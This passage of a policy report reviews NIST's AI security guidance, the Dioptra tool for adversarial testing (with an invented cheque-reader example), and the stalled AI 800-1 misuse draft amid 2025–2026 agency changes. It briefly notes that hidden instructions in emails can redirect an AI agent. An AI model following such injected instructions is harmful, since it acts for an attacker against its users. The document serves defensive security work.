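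| RV.2.2.R2 | Be prepared to roll back to an earlier model | Set criteria for when to stop using a model and when to roll back |

The software trade association BSA (2024) had asked NIST to revise its advice on provenance and on reverting to earlier models. NIST did so, though other commenters may have asked for the same changes. Both revisions are improvements. A company that trains on billions of web pages could not have verified where every page came from, and buyers learn more from a list of the gaps than from a promise the supplier cannot keep. Under the new advice on reverting, developers decide what would justify it before they are under pressure to keep a product running. Reverting is also not always safer, because an earlier model may have flaws of its own.

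The change from detection to prevention is harder to defend, because adversarial training comes with no guarantee.

OpenPolicy mostly wanted more automation. It proposed adding automated tools or continuous checks to dozens of items, and it wanted continuous audits of models, but NIST kept periodic ones. Automation suits work on this scale, and the final version calls for it, but OpenPolicy also named several security start-ups it works with, which stand to gain from such advice. NIST did not adopt a smaller suggestion, to add automated agents to the list of threats that developers should model, though it looks better in hindsight.

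Other commenters wanted a different structure. The industry association M3AAWG proposed organising the guidance around an AI-specific life cycle, with more on supply chains and AI coding tools (*Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group*). NIST kept the general software life cycle and encouraged developers to adapt the profile to their own. IBM asked for a clear division of responsibilities among model providers, system producers and buyers across the practices (Livesay, 2024, *IBM to NIST*). The final version leaves this division to agreements between them, and its table has no column showing who would normally do each task. Such a column would have helped small buyers most, because they have the least power to negotiate and may not know what to ask for.

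In *BSA Senior Director of Policy Henry Young Comments*, Friedman quotes Young praising the final profile for helping organisations take a risk-based approach.

### Current status and newer controls

NIST still listed SP 800-218A as a final publication in March 2026, more than a year after Trump revoked the executive order that commissioned it, and its publication page carried no withdrawal notice in May. The revocation did not automatically withdraw the document, because NIST issued it under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014.

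In June 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14306, directing NIST to update the underlying SSDF. The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata et al., 2025), published that December, adds two practices. PO.6 covers continual improvement of organisations' security processes, and PS.4 covers robust and reliable software updates, preferably with customers controlling their timing. In slides on the revision, NIST planned a final version by 31 March 2026, but in May its *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed version 1.1 as the final one.

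NIST's summary of the revision mentions no changes specific to AI, so developers still need SP 800-218A for AI-specific guidance. PS.4 could still matter to them. If a company uses a model through an API, the supplier may replace the model without warning, and prompts the company had tested may then produce different answers. Control over updates would give the company time to test the new model first. Once version 1.2 is final, developers will have to combine a profile written for version 1.1 with a newer framework unless NIST also revises SP 800-218A.

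Federal agencies no longer have to require software suppliers to attest that they follow practices drawn from the SSDF. The White House budget office imposed that requirement in 2022 with memorandum M-22-18 and rescinded it in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, which leaves each agency to decide what assurance it needs. An agency can still ask for an attestation, and it could write tasks from SP 800-218A into a contract, so the evidence a supplier must provide may differ from one agency to another.

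NIST has also begun to address the operation of AI systems, which SP 800-218A leaves out. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for information systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. The proposed overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Federal agencies already have to choose controls from SP 800-53 for their systems, so the overlays could affect their daily work more directly than a voluntary profile like SP 800-218A does.

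A separate draft, the Cyber AI Profile, adds priorities for AI to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. It does not replace any existing framework, as Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* notes. Two industry groups supported the idea in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile*, partly because many organisations already use the Cybersecurity Framework.

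When NIST asked in early 2026 how to secure AI agents, Amazon, Microsoft and most other respondents wanted it to keep adding to existing documents, including SP 800-53 and SP 800-218A, rather than create a new framework, according to the Technology Policy Institute. This would spare them from reconciling another set of terms. For agents, SP 800-53 is a better starting point than SP 800-218A. Attackers can hide instructions in emails that an agent reads while it is running, and a developer could complete all 48 tasks in SP 800-218A without deciding which emails the agent may read or what it may do after reading them.

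## Dioptra, NIST's software for testing models under attack

Task PW.3.3 of SP 800-218A calls for testing models with adversarial samples, and NIST's taxonomy can help a developer decide which attacks to try. Dioptra is NIST's free software for running these tests and recording the results. A developer can use it to measure how much accuracy a model loses under an attack and how much of that accuracy a defence restores, and the record lets other people repeat the measurement.

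Good records matter because the number of tests grows quickly. According to *Motivation*, a page of NIST's Dioptra documentation, researchers have mostly evaluated defences under a narrow range of conditions, although a defence may face many combinations of attack, model and data set. Five attacks, four defences, three model designs and two data sets make 120 combinations, and trying each attack at five strengths makes 600. Someone running 600 tests by hand is likely to lose track of which settings produced which result.

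### Origins as a security testbed

Dioptra is older than Executive Order 14110. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) described a modular system in which researchers could swap data sets, models, attacks and defences. Harold Booth of NIST, who led the project, was later the first author of SP 800-218A. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, publicly showed a first version in July 2022, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022). A NIST spokesperson said that Dioptra remained an alpha, or early test version, until NIST released version 1.0.0 on 26 July 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*.

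NIST presents that release as part of its response to the order. The order may have sped up the release, but NIST had started the project at least two years before Biden signed it.

NIST has since widened Dioptra's stated purpose. On PyPI (2026), the main public index of Python packages, the summary of version 1.0.0 describes a tool for machine-learning security researchers. The summary of version 1.1.0 describes a tool for assessing the "trustworthy characteristics" of AI, which include fairness and privacy as well as security. The longer description of version 1.1.0, NIST's *Dioptra*, links the software to the Measure function of the AI RMF. NIST expects developers to use Dioptra while building a model, buyers before purchasing one, and auditors when checking one.

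### How an experiment runs

Dioptra is mainly a way to run the user's own code in an organised and repeatable manner, and the code has to be in the programming language Python. NIST's *Workflow Architecture* sets out five steps:

1. **Write the functions.** A function is a piece of code that does one job, such as loading images, altering them or counting correct answers.
2. **Register them in a plugin.** A plugin is a collection of Python files whose functions Dioptra can run. The user marks each function with one extra line of code and lists its inputs and outputs. NIST calls a registered function a task.
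3. **Define an entrypoint.** This is a reusable template for a sequence of tasks. It contains a task graph, a text file that names each step and the earlier results it needs, and parameters, which are settings the user can change from run to run.
4. **Create an experiment.** This is a container for related entrypoints and their runs.
5. **Run a job.** A job is one run of an entrypoint with particular settings, for instance an attack strength of 0.1.

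Users add attacks, defences and metrics at the second step. An attack might be a function that takes images and returns altered ones, and a defence that blurs images has the same form. A metric is a number that Dioptra records for a step, such as the accuracy that a scoring function calculates. This design makes it easy to add a new attack, but Dioptra cannot check whether the attack is well written.

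Dioptra can catch simpler mistakes. As NIST's *Entrypoints* explains, every parameter and task has a declared type, such as a whole number, a table of data or a trained model. Dioptra checks that the types match before a run, so it would flag an entrypoint that passes text to a task expecting a table. An attack that alters images in the wrong direction would pass this check because its output is still a set of images. The user should therefore try each attack on an undefended model first. If accuracy barely falls, the attack may be faulty.

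The user submits a job through a web page or a Python program. According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, the central program then places the job in a queue, where it waits for a worker. A worker is a Docker container, a sealed package holding the code libraries the job needs. It runs the tasks in order and records statistics, metrics and any files the job produces. Everything can run on one laptop, but a large project can spread the workers over several powerful machines. If each of the 600 tests takes ten minutes, one worker would need 100 hours to run them all, and ten workers running in parallel would finish in 10 hours.

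Jobs can also build on each other. A training job can save its model as an artifact, an output that Dioptra writes to disk, and a later job can load that model and attack it. NIST's *Dioptra Components* defines a snapshot as a specific version of a resource, such as a plugin, an entrypoint or an artifact. Dioptra takes snapshots automatically, so a user who edits an attack in June can still find out which version produced the results from May. According to NIST, Dioptra also links each artifact to a snapshot of the code that saved it and uses that version to load it.

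NIST's introductory tutorials teach these steps with simple tasks. *Running Hello World* has the user write a function that prints a greeting, register it, put it in an entrypoint, run it and find the greeting in the job's log. The job will wait forever if the queue's name does not exactly match the one in the worker's settings. *Building a Multi-Step Workflow* has the user draw random numbers, add noise to them and transform the result. The task graph sets the mean and variance of the noise and a random seed, a starting number that produces the same "random" noise each time. In *Saving Artifacts*, the user stores the outputs. None of these exercises involves attacking a model, so the following example is invented.

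### Testing a cheque reader

A bank has a model that reads handwritten digits on cheques. The bank wants to know how well the model withstands the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel's brightness by at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. It has 1,000 test images, each showing one digit.

It creates three entrypoints. The first trains a model and saves it, the second loads a model and the test images and saves altered images, and the third counts how many images a model reads correctly. The bank runs the first entrypoint twice, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training. It also tries a cheaper defence, blurring each image before the ordinary model reads it. Changing ε from one job to the next gives these accuracies:

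| Attack strength (ε) | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with blurring | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 93% |
| 0.10 | 42% | 78% | 88% |
| 0.20 | 9% | 50% | 70% |

At ε = 0.10, the attack costs the ordinary model 98 − 42 = 56 percentage points. The share of this loss that a defence restores is

(accuracy with the defence − accuracy without it) / accuracy lost.

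That is (88 − 42) / 56 ≈ 82% for adversarial training and (78 − 42) / 56 ≈ 64% for blurring. Blurring looks attractive because it lowers accuracy by only one point when nobody is attacking and doesn't require the bank to train a new model.

However, the comparison is unfair. The bank attacked the adversarially trained model with new images altered to fool that model, but it tested blurring with images altered to fool the ordinary model without blurring. An attacker who knows about the blurring can account for it when calculating the changes. When the bank runs this stronger attack, accuracy falls to 46%, so blurring restores only (46 − 42) / 56 ≈ 7% of the loss.

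Someone reading only a short summary of the first test couldn't spot this mistake. A reviewer who knew what to look for could find it in the bank's Dioptra records, which list the model and settings used to make each set of altered images.

Chance also affects the results, since training usually starts from random weights. Suppose the bank repeats adversarial training with four more random seeds, and the five models score 88%, 86.5%, 89%, 85.5% and 87% at ε = 0.10, an average of 87.2%. Another defence that scores 89% in a single run is not clearly better, and the bank should repeat that test too before choosing.

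### Choosing what to measure

Accuracy on single digits is also a poor measure for the bank, because a cheque reader has to get the whole amount right. At the 2022 showing, Booth advised users to choose metrics that suit how they will use a model, Nextgov reported. If an amount has four digits and errors are independent, the ordinary model reads 0.98⁴ ≈ 92% of honest cheques correctly and the adversarially trained model reads 0.96⁴ ≈ 85%. The defence therefore lowers accuracy by two percentage points on digits and about seven on whole amounts.

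Whether adversarial training is worthwhile for the bank depends on facts that Dioptra doesn't provide. Suppose that in every 100,000 cheques, fraudsters have altered ten at a strength of ε = 0.10, and that the bank loses $2,000 each time the model misreads one of them. The ordinary model reads 0.42⁴ ≈ 3% of the altered amounts correctly and the adversarially trained model reads 0.88⁴ ≈ 60%, so the defence prevents about 5.7 frauds and saves $11,400. But the adversarially trained model also misreads about 7,300 more unaltered cheques. If staff can correct each one for 50 cents, the extra work costs about $3,700 and the bank still saves money. At $2 each, the work costs $14,600, which is more than the defence saves.

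Dioptra would report the same accuracies in both cases. It sets no pass mark, so the bank has to supply the costs and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The bank also has to choose the attacks. In 2022, NIST advised users to identify the threats they face, the relevant attacks and suitable metrics, according to Potomac Officers Club's *NIST Showcases Platform for Testing Cybersecurity Solutions for Machine Learning Products*. Results hold only for the attacks tried. A fraudster with a pen cannot easily change every pixel of a scanned cheque by a calculated amount, but can turn a 1 into a 7 with one stroke. The table has no results for that attack. The bank could write a plugin that adds pen strokes, and would probably learn more from it than from testing a fifth value of ε.

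The emphasis on small changes to pictures comes partly from Dioptra's history. NIST first built it to test image classifiers, according to SC Media. NIST still uses attacks on predictive models as its motivating example, with pictures altered by faint noise or colourful printed patches. Scoring is simple for an image of a digit because it has one right answer. To test a chatbot, a user has to supply a method of judging its replies, and a weak method would make the results unreliable however carefully Dioptra recorded them.

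### Supported models, maintenance and use

Dioptra 1.1.0 comes with workers for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries for building neural networks. These workers run on ordinary processors, and NIST also provides versions for graphics chips, which train large models much faster. Users can build other workers, so in principle Dioptra can test any model that Python code can run.

When NIST released Dioptra 1.0.0, Huang reported in Blue Tech Wave, a technology news site, that it supported only models users could download, not those available only through an API, such as GPT-4. The plugin system might get around this limit for black-box attacks, because a Python function can send prompts to a hosted model and record the replies.

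NIST also suggests using Dioptra to give a red team access to a model in a controlled environment. Users must log in, but as of version 1.1.0 NIST described access controls as "coming soon", and the documentation lists only one group of users, called "public". A company that wants to protect a model's weights should therefore give outside testers a separate installation containing only what they need. Parts of the documentation are also unfinished, such as the plugin reference page, which has placeholder text where it should explain the order of a function's inputs.

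NIST is still maintaining the software. Version 1.1.0 came out on 19 February 2026 and was still the latest release on PyPI in late May. Its listed authors work at NIST and the non-profit MITRE. In January, NIST's *NCCoE Project Portfolio* (2026) listed Dioptra as an active project, with work under way to make it easier to use, help people design experiments and add open-source libraries. NIST also planned to demonstrate it on genomic data during 2026, which would extend its use beyond images.

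Dioptra's users choose their own data and run their own tests. In July, NIST (2026) announced a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in which it tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment.

There is no known published case of an organisation outside the project using Dioptra to test a model. The OECD's entry *Dioptra* lists the software in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but a listing doesn't show that anyone has used it. Companies may be using it privately, since few want to publish their models' weaknesses. The main reason to use Dioptra instead of homemade scripts is that other people can repeat the results, but no outside laboratory is known to have published a repeat of a Dioptra test.

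## What happened to the guidance after January 2025

NIST had already released Dioptra when Biden left office, and it continued to improve the software. The misuse guidance, AI 800-1, was still a draft. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft on 15 January 2025 and asked for comments by 15 March. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the guidance. The revocation did not stop the work at once, as NIST kept the comment period open and updated its announcement of the draft on 4 February. NIST has made no known announcement about the draft since comments closed.

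### What the revocation removed

Trump's Executive Order 14148 cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda. The text printed in the Federal Register (2025) lists Biden's AI order between an order on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The opening statement of purpose in Trump's order does not mention AI.

Revoking the executive order canceled its instructions to agencies, so NIST no longer had to write guidelines for developers of dual-use foundation models. The revocation also removed the order's provisions on red-team reports and critical infrastructure, which could have given NIST's guidance legal force. But an executive order cannot repeal a law, and section 4 of Trump's order preserves any authority agencies have by law.

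NIST has plenty. Congress set out the agency's AI work in section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which it enacted with the 2020 Act that called for the AI RMF. Some of that work is compulsory and some is optional:

| Work described in the statute | Must NIST do it? | Closest documents |
|---|---|---|
| Advance standards and guidelines for AI | Yes, in general terms | Any of them |
| Develop a voluntary risk framework and update it periodically | Yes | AI RMF |
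| Support best practices for safety, security and resistance to adversarial attacks | No | AI 800-1, AI 100-2, SP 800-218A |
| Set up testbeds to study failures of AI systems and attacks on them | No | Dioptra |

NIST could therefore finish AI 800-1 without a new order, but it breaks no law by leaving the draft unfinished. The statute authorised $93.7 million for all this work in fiscal year 2025, the last year for which it set an amount, but Congress still has to provide the money in a spending bill.

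A final NIST publication remains in place after the order that prompted it is revoked, unless NIST withdraws it. Trump started two reviews that could have led to withdrawals. In Executive Order 14148, he told two White House policy directors to review all government actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he told White House advisers and agencies to identify actions under Biden's AI order that conflicted with a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. Trump named two White House budget office memoranda for revision within 60 days, but no NIST documents. Neither review is known to have led NIST to withdraw any of the documents in the table.

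The misuse draft was more exposed than the others because it was still tied to the revoked order. The title of NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* cited the specific paragraph of the order. The institute had also relied on the October 2024 memorandum on national security, but Executive Order 14148 put all of Biden's national security memoranda under review. On 17 March 2025, two days after comments closed, Trump reported the revocation to Congress in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Of the three legal bases the institute had cited for its draft, only the 2020 Act was then secure.

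### New names and new instructions

In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the institute published "risk-based mitigation guidelines and safety mechanisms" for advanced AI. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* describes the new centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. The centre would still help write guidelines, but for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. Guidance on measuring misuse fits that description better than advice on when a company should delay a release or halt development.

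The next instructions came in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had commissioned in Executive Order 14179. According to NIST, he used the plan to direct CAISI to work with leading American AI developers. NIST also attributes its later work on managing AI incidents to the plan. The plan restored some of the presidential backing NIST had lost in January, but neither task required it to finish AI 800-1.

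In June 2026 Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a role in testing models somewhat like the one Biden had planned for NIST. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to have a model assessed, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. NIST has a smaller role. The departments that design the process must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, along with several other officials.

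The order's section on frontier models cannot be used as a basis for compulsory licensing, and the order does not mention AI 800-1, the misuse draft. A company could therefore take part without following any of the draft's practices. Outsiders will also find the NSA's threshold harder to criticise than anything in NIST's drafts, because the benchmark is classified.

The centre's name changed for the second time on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order covers agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. "Super intelligence" means whatever federal law already defines as AI. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael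 Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) points out that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now.

CAISI became CAISSI in this switch. By 30 September NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017; the page dates from that year), but the page still used the AI Risk Management Framework's old name. In early December Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some other agencies still used "AI". The main nuisance for people using the guidance is that a search for "AI" can miss the newest drafts, while a search for "SI" can miss everything older. A supplier whose existing federal contract cites SP 800-218A should not need to change the wording.

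### The testing centre in late 2026

By the time it became CAISSI, the centre was short of leaders and money. In April 2026 a new director joined and left within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

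That sum would pay for only eight uplift studies a year of the size in the earlier example, even if the centre did nothing else. Each study would have 120 people in each of two groups and, at an assumed $5,000 per participant, would cost $1.2 million.

The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, Congress began asking why, a month after the centre had worked with the British institute to test Kimi K3. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, although the centre tests models like OpenAI's.

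Meanwhile the White House was taking a larger part in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. According to the same report, the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI.

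In November the AP reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The AP's sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously, so this account is less certain than the budget or the vacancy, but it agrees with The Information's. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks.

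Some critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials will soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding.

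The critics have the better case as long as the results stay secret. The administration has made American dominance in AI its policy, so it has an obvious reason to prefer good news about American models. If the centre published its tests, other laboratories could try to repeat them, and a softened finding would be easier to catch. Without publication, outsiders can judge a finding only by who supervises the testers. More money would let the centre run more tests but would not solve this problem.

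### What NIST published that autumn

NIST as a whole kept publishing on AI. In November 2026 alone, it released a workshop report on AI incidents, the draft taxonomy focused on agents (SP 2400-102e2026) and the draft on uplift studies (SP 2400-801). These releases are consistent with the AP's report, because the halted reports were about particular AI systems, while the new drafts cover attacks and testing methods. SP 2400-801, for example, explains how to measure uplift but does not report whether any particular model provides it.

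The centre also continued to issue guidance, joining the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA in October to publish *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026).

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published as IR 8621, reports on a 14 May 2026 workshop attended by more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. It covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Its scope is much broader than that of the draft AI 800-1, which deals only with deliberate misuse. If an AI customer-service agent misreads a request and deletes a company's order records, AI 800-1 doesn't apply, but the company still has to stop the agent, restore the records and find out what happened.

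IR 8621 records what participants said about current practice, gaps in preparation and who should do what. It is therefore a source of ideas for future guidance, and companies should not treat it as a set of recommendations from NIST. The areas it identifies for further work are:

- updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, including SP 800-61;
- exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents;
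- monitoring systems and collecting evidence;
- sharing information about incidents;
- clarifying how developers, deployers and users should coordinate and who is responsible for what.

The last item includes the question of who should warn the victims, which was left open in the earlier ransomware example. Nearly two years after the misuse draft, NIST still listed it as future work.

### Where each document stands

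NIST's website shows AI 800-1 only as a draft. In March 2026 its *Guidelines* page still listed the second public draft and invited comments by a deadline that had passed a year earlier, and the draft's announcement had no update. NIST has made no known statement since then that it has finalised, withdrawn or replaced the document. The title page still names the U.S. AI Safety Institute and Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary.

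NIST is not known to have described SP 2400-801 or AI 800-2, two of its newer publications, as a successor to AI 800-1. SP 2400-801 covers only uplift studies, and AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks. Readers might mistake SP 2400-801 for a renumbered AI 800-1 because the taxonomy's number changed from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102, and AI 800-2 looks like a sequel because of its number.

| Document | On 20 January 2025 | Last known official action | Present status |
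|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, misuse guidance | Second public draft, five days old | Comment period closed on 15 March 2025 | Unfinished draft; no known final version, withdrawal or replacement |
| AI 100-2, taxonomy of attacks | 2024 edition final; next one not yet published | Draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026 | The March 2025 edition is the latest final one |
| SP 800-218A, secure development | Final | Final publication on 26 July 2024 | Final, with no notice of withdrawal in May 2026; NIST is revising the framework it builds on |
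| Dioptra, testing software | Version 1.0.0 | Version 1.1.0 on 19 February 2026 | Maintained |

Developers can still follow AI 800-1, and buyers can still write parts of it into contracts. Copying the relevant wording into a contract is safer than citing the draft by number, because NIST could still change the draft.

### Why the misuse draft stalled

NIST has given no known reason, and four documents are too few to identify one. AI 800-1 differs from the other three in several ways, so almost any of those differences could look like the cause. Other events since January 2025 help narrow down the possible causes.

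AI 800-1 may have stalled without anyone deciding to stop it, simply because it was a draft and nobody finished it. But unfinished documents could still be published under the new administration. The 2025 edition of the taxonomy was also unpublished when Trump took office, and NIST released it on 24 March, nine days after comments on AI 800-1 closed. The taxonomy had the advantage of never having depended on Biden's order.

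Another explanation, that the administration favours security over safety, fits only part of the evidence. The three documents that fared better are mainly about protecting AI systems from attack, and NIST has put much of its recent effort into that subject. In Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), a NIST official named Pillitteri says her team and CAISI are developing security controls for generative, predictive and agentic AI, and that speed is the administration's priority. But AI 800-1, with its long appendices on weapons and cyberattacks, is a security document too. NIST also returned to the misuse of models in 2026, with the Kimi K3 assessment and the uplift draft, so the subject cannot have been off limits.

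As far as is known, NIST has not returned to the misuse draft's advice on deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The Trump administration may well have less use for that advice than for better tests, given the objection to "overly burdensome regulation" in Trump's Executive Order 14409. This is a guess from a pattern, but it is plausible because voluntary advice can acquire legal force.

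The documents also came from different parts of NIST. AI 800-1 belonged to the AI Safety Institute, whose name and mission changed within five months of the revocation. The other three came from NIST staff with longer-running cybersecurity programmes. One of the taxonomy's 2025 authors worked at the institute, but a NIST scientist outside it led the project. The changes at the institute probably mattered, but its successor had time for other work, including a request for ideas on securing agents in January 2026. The changes of director cannot explain the delay to AI 800-1, because they began in April 2026, more than a year after comments had closed. A small budget is a better explanation, because the new centre had to choose what to work on, and its known instructions did not include finishing its predecessor's draft.

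The politics of the phrase "AI safety" probably don't fully explain the delay. The administration took "safety" out of the institute's name, which made quick approval unlikely for a document with the old name on its cover. But NIST could have removed the old name at any time in the past 20 months, and it retitled its main AI page within a day of the September order. By September 2026, Trump himself was asking AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News.

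AI 800-1 most likely stalled for a combination of reasons. It was the only one of the four documents that was both unfinished and commissioned by the revoked order, and it belonged to an institute whose mission soon changed. It could have stalled through neglect, or someone may have decided against it. The public record would look the same either way.
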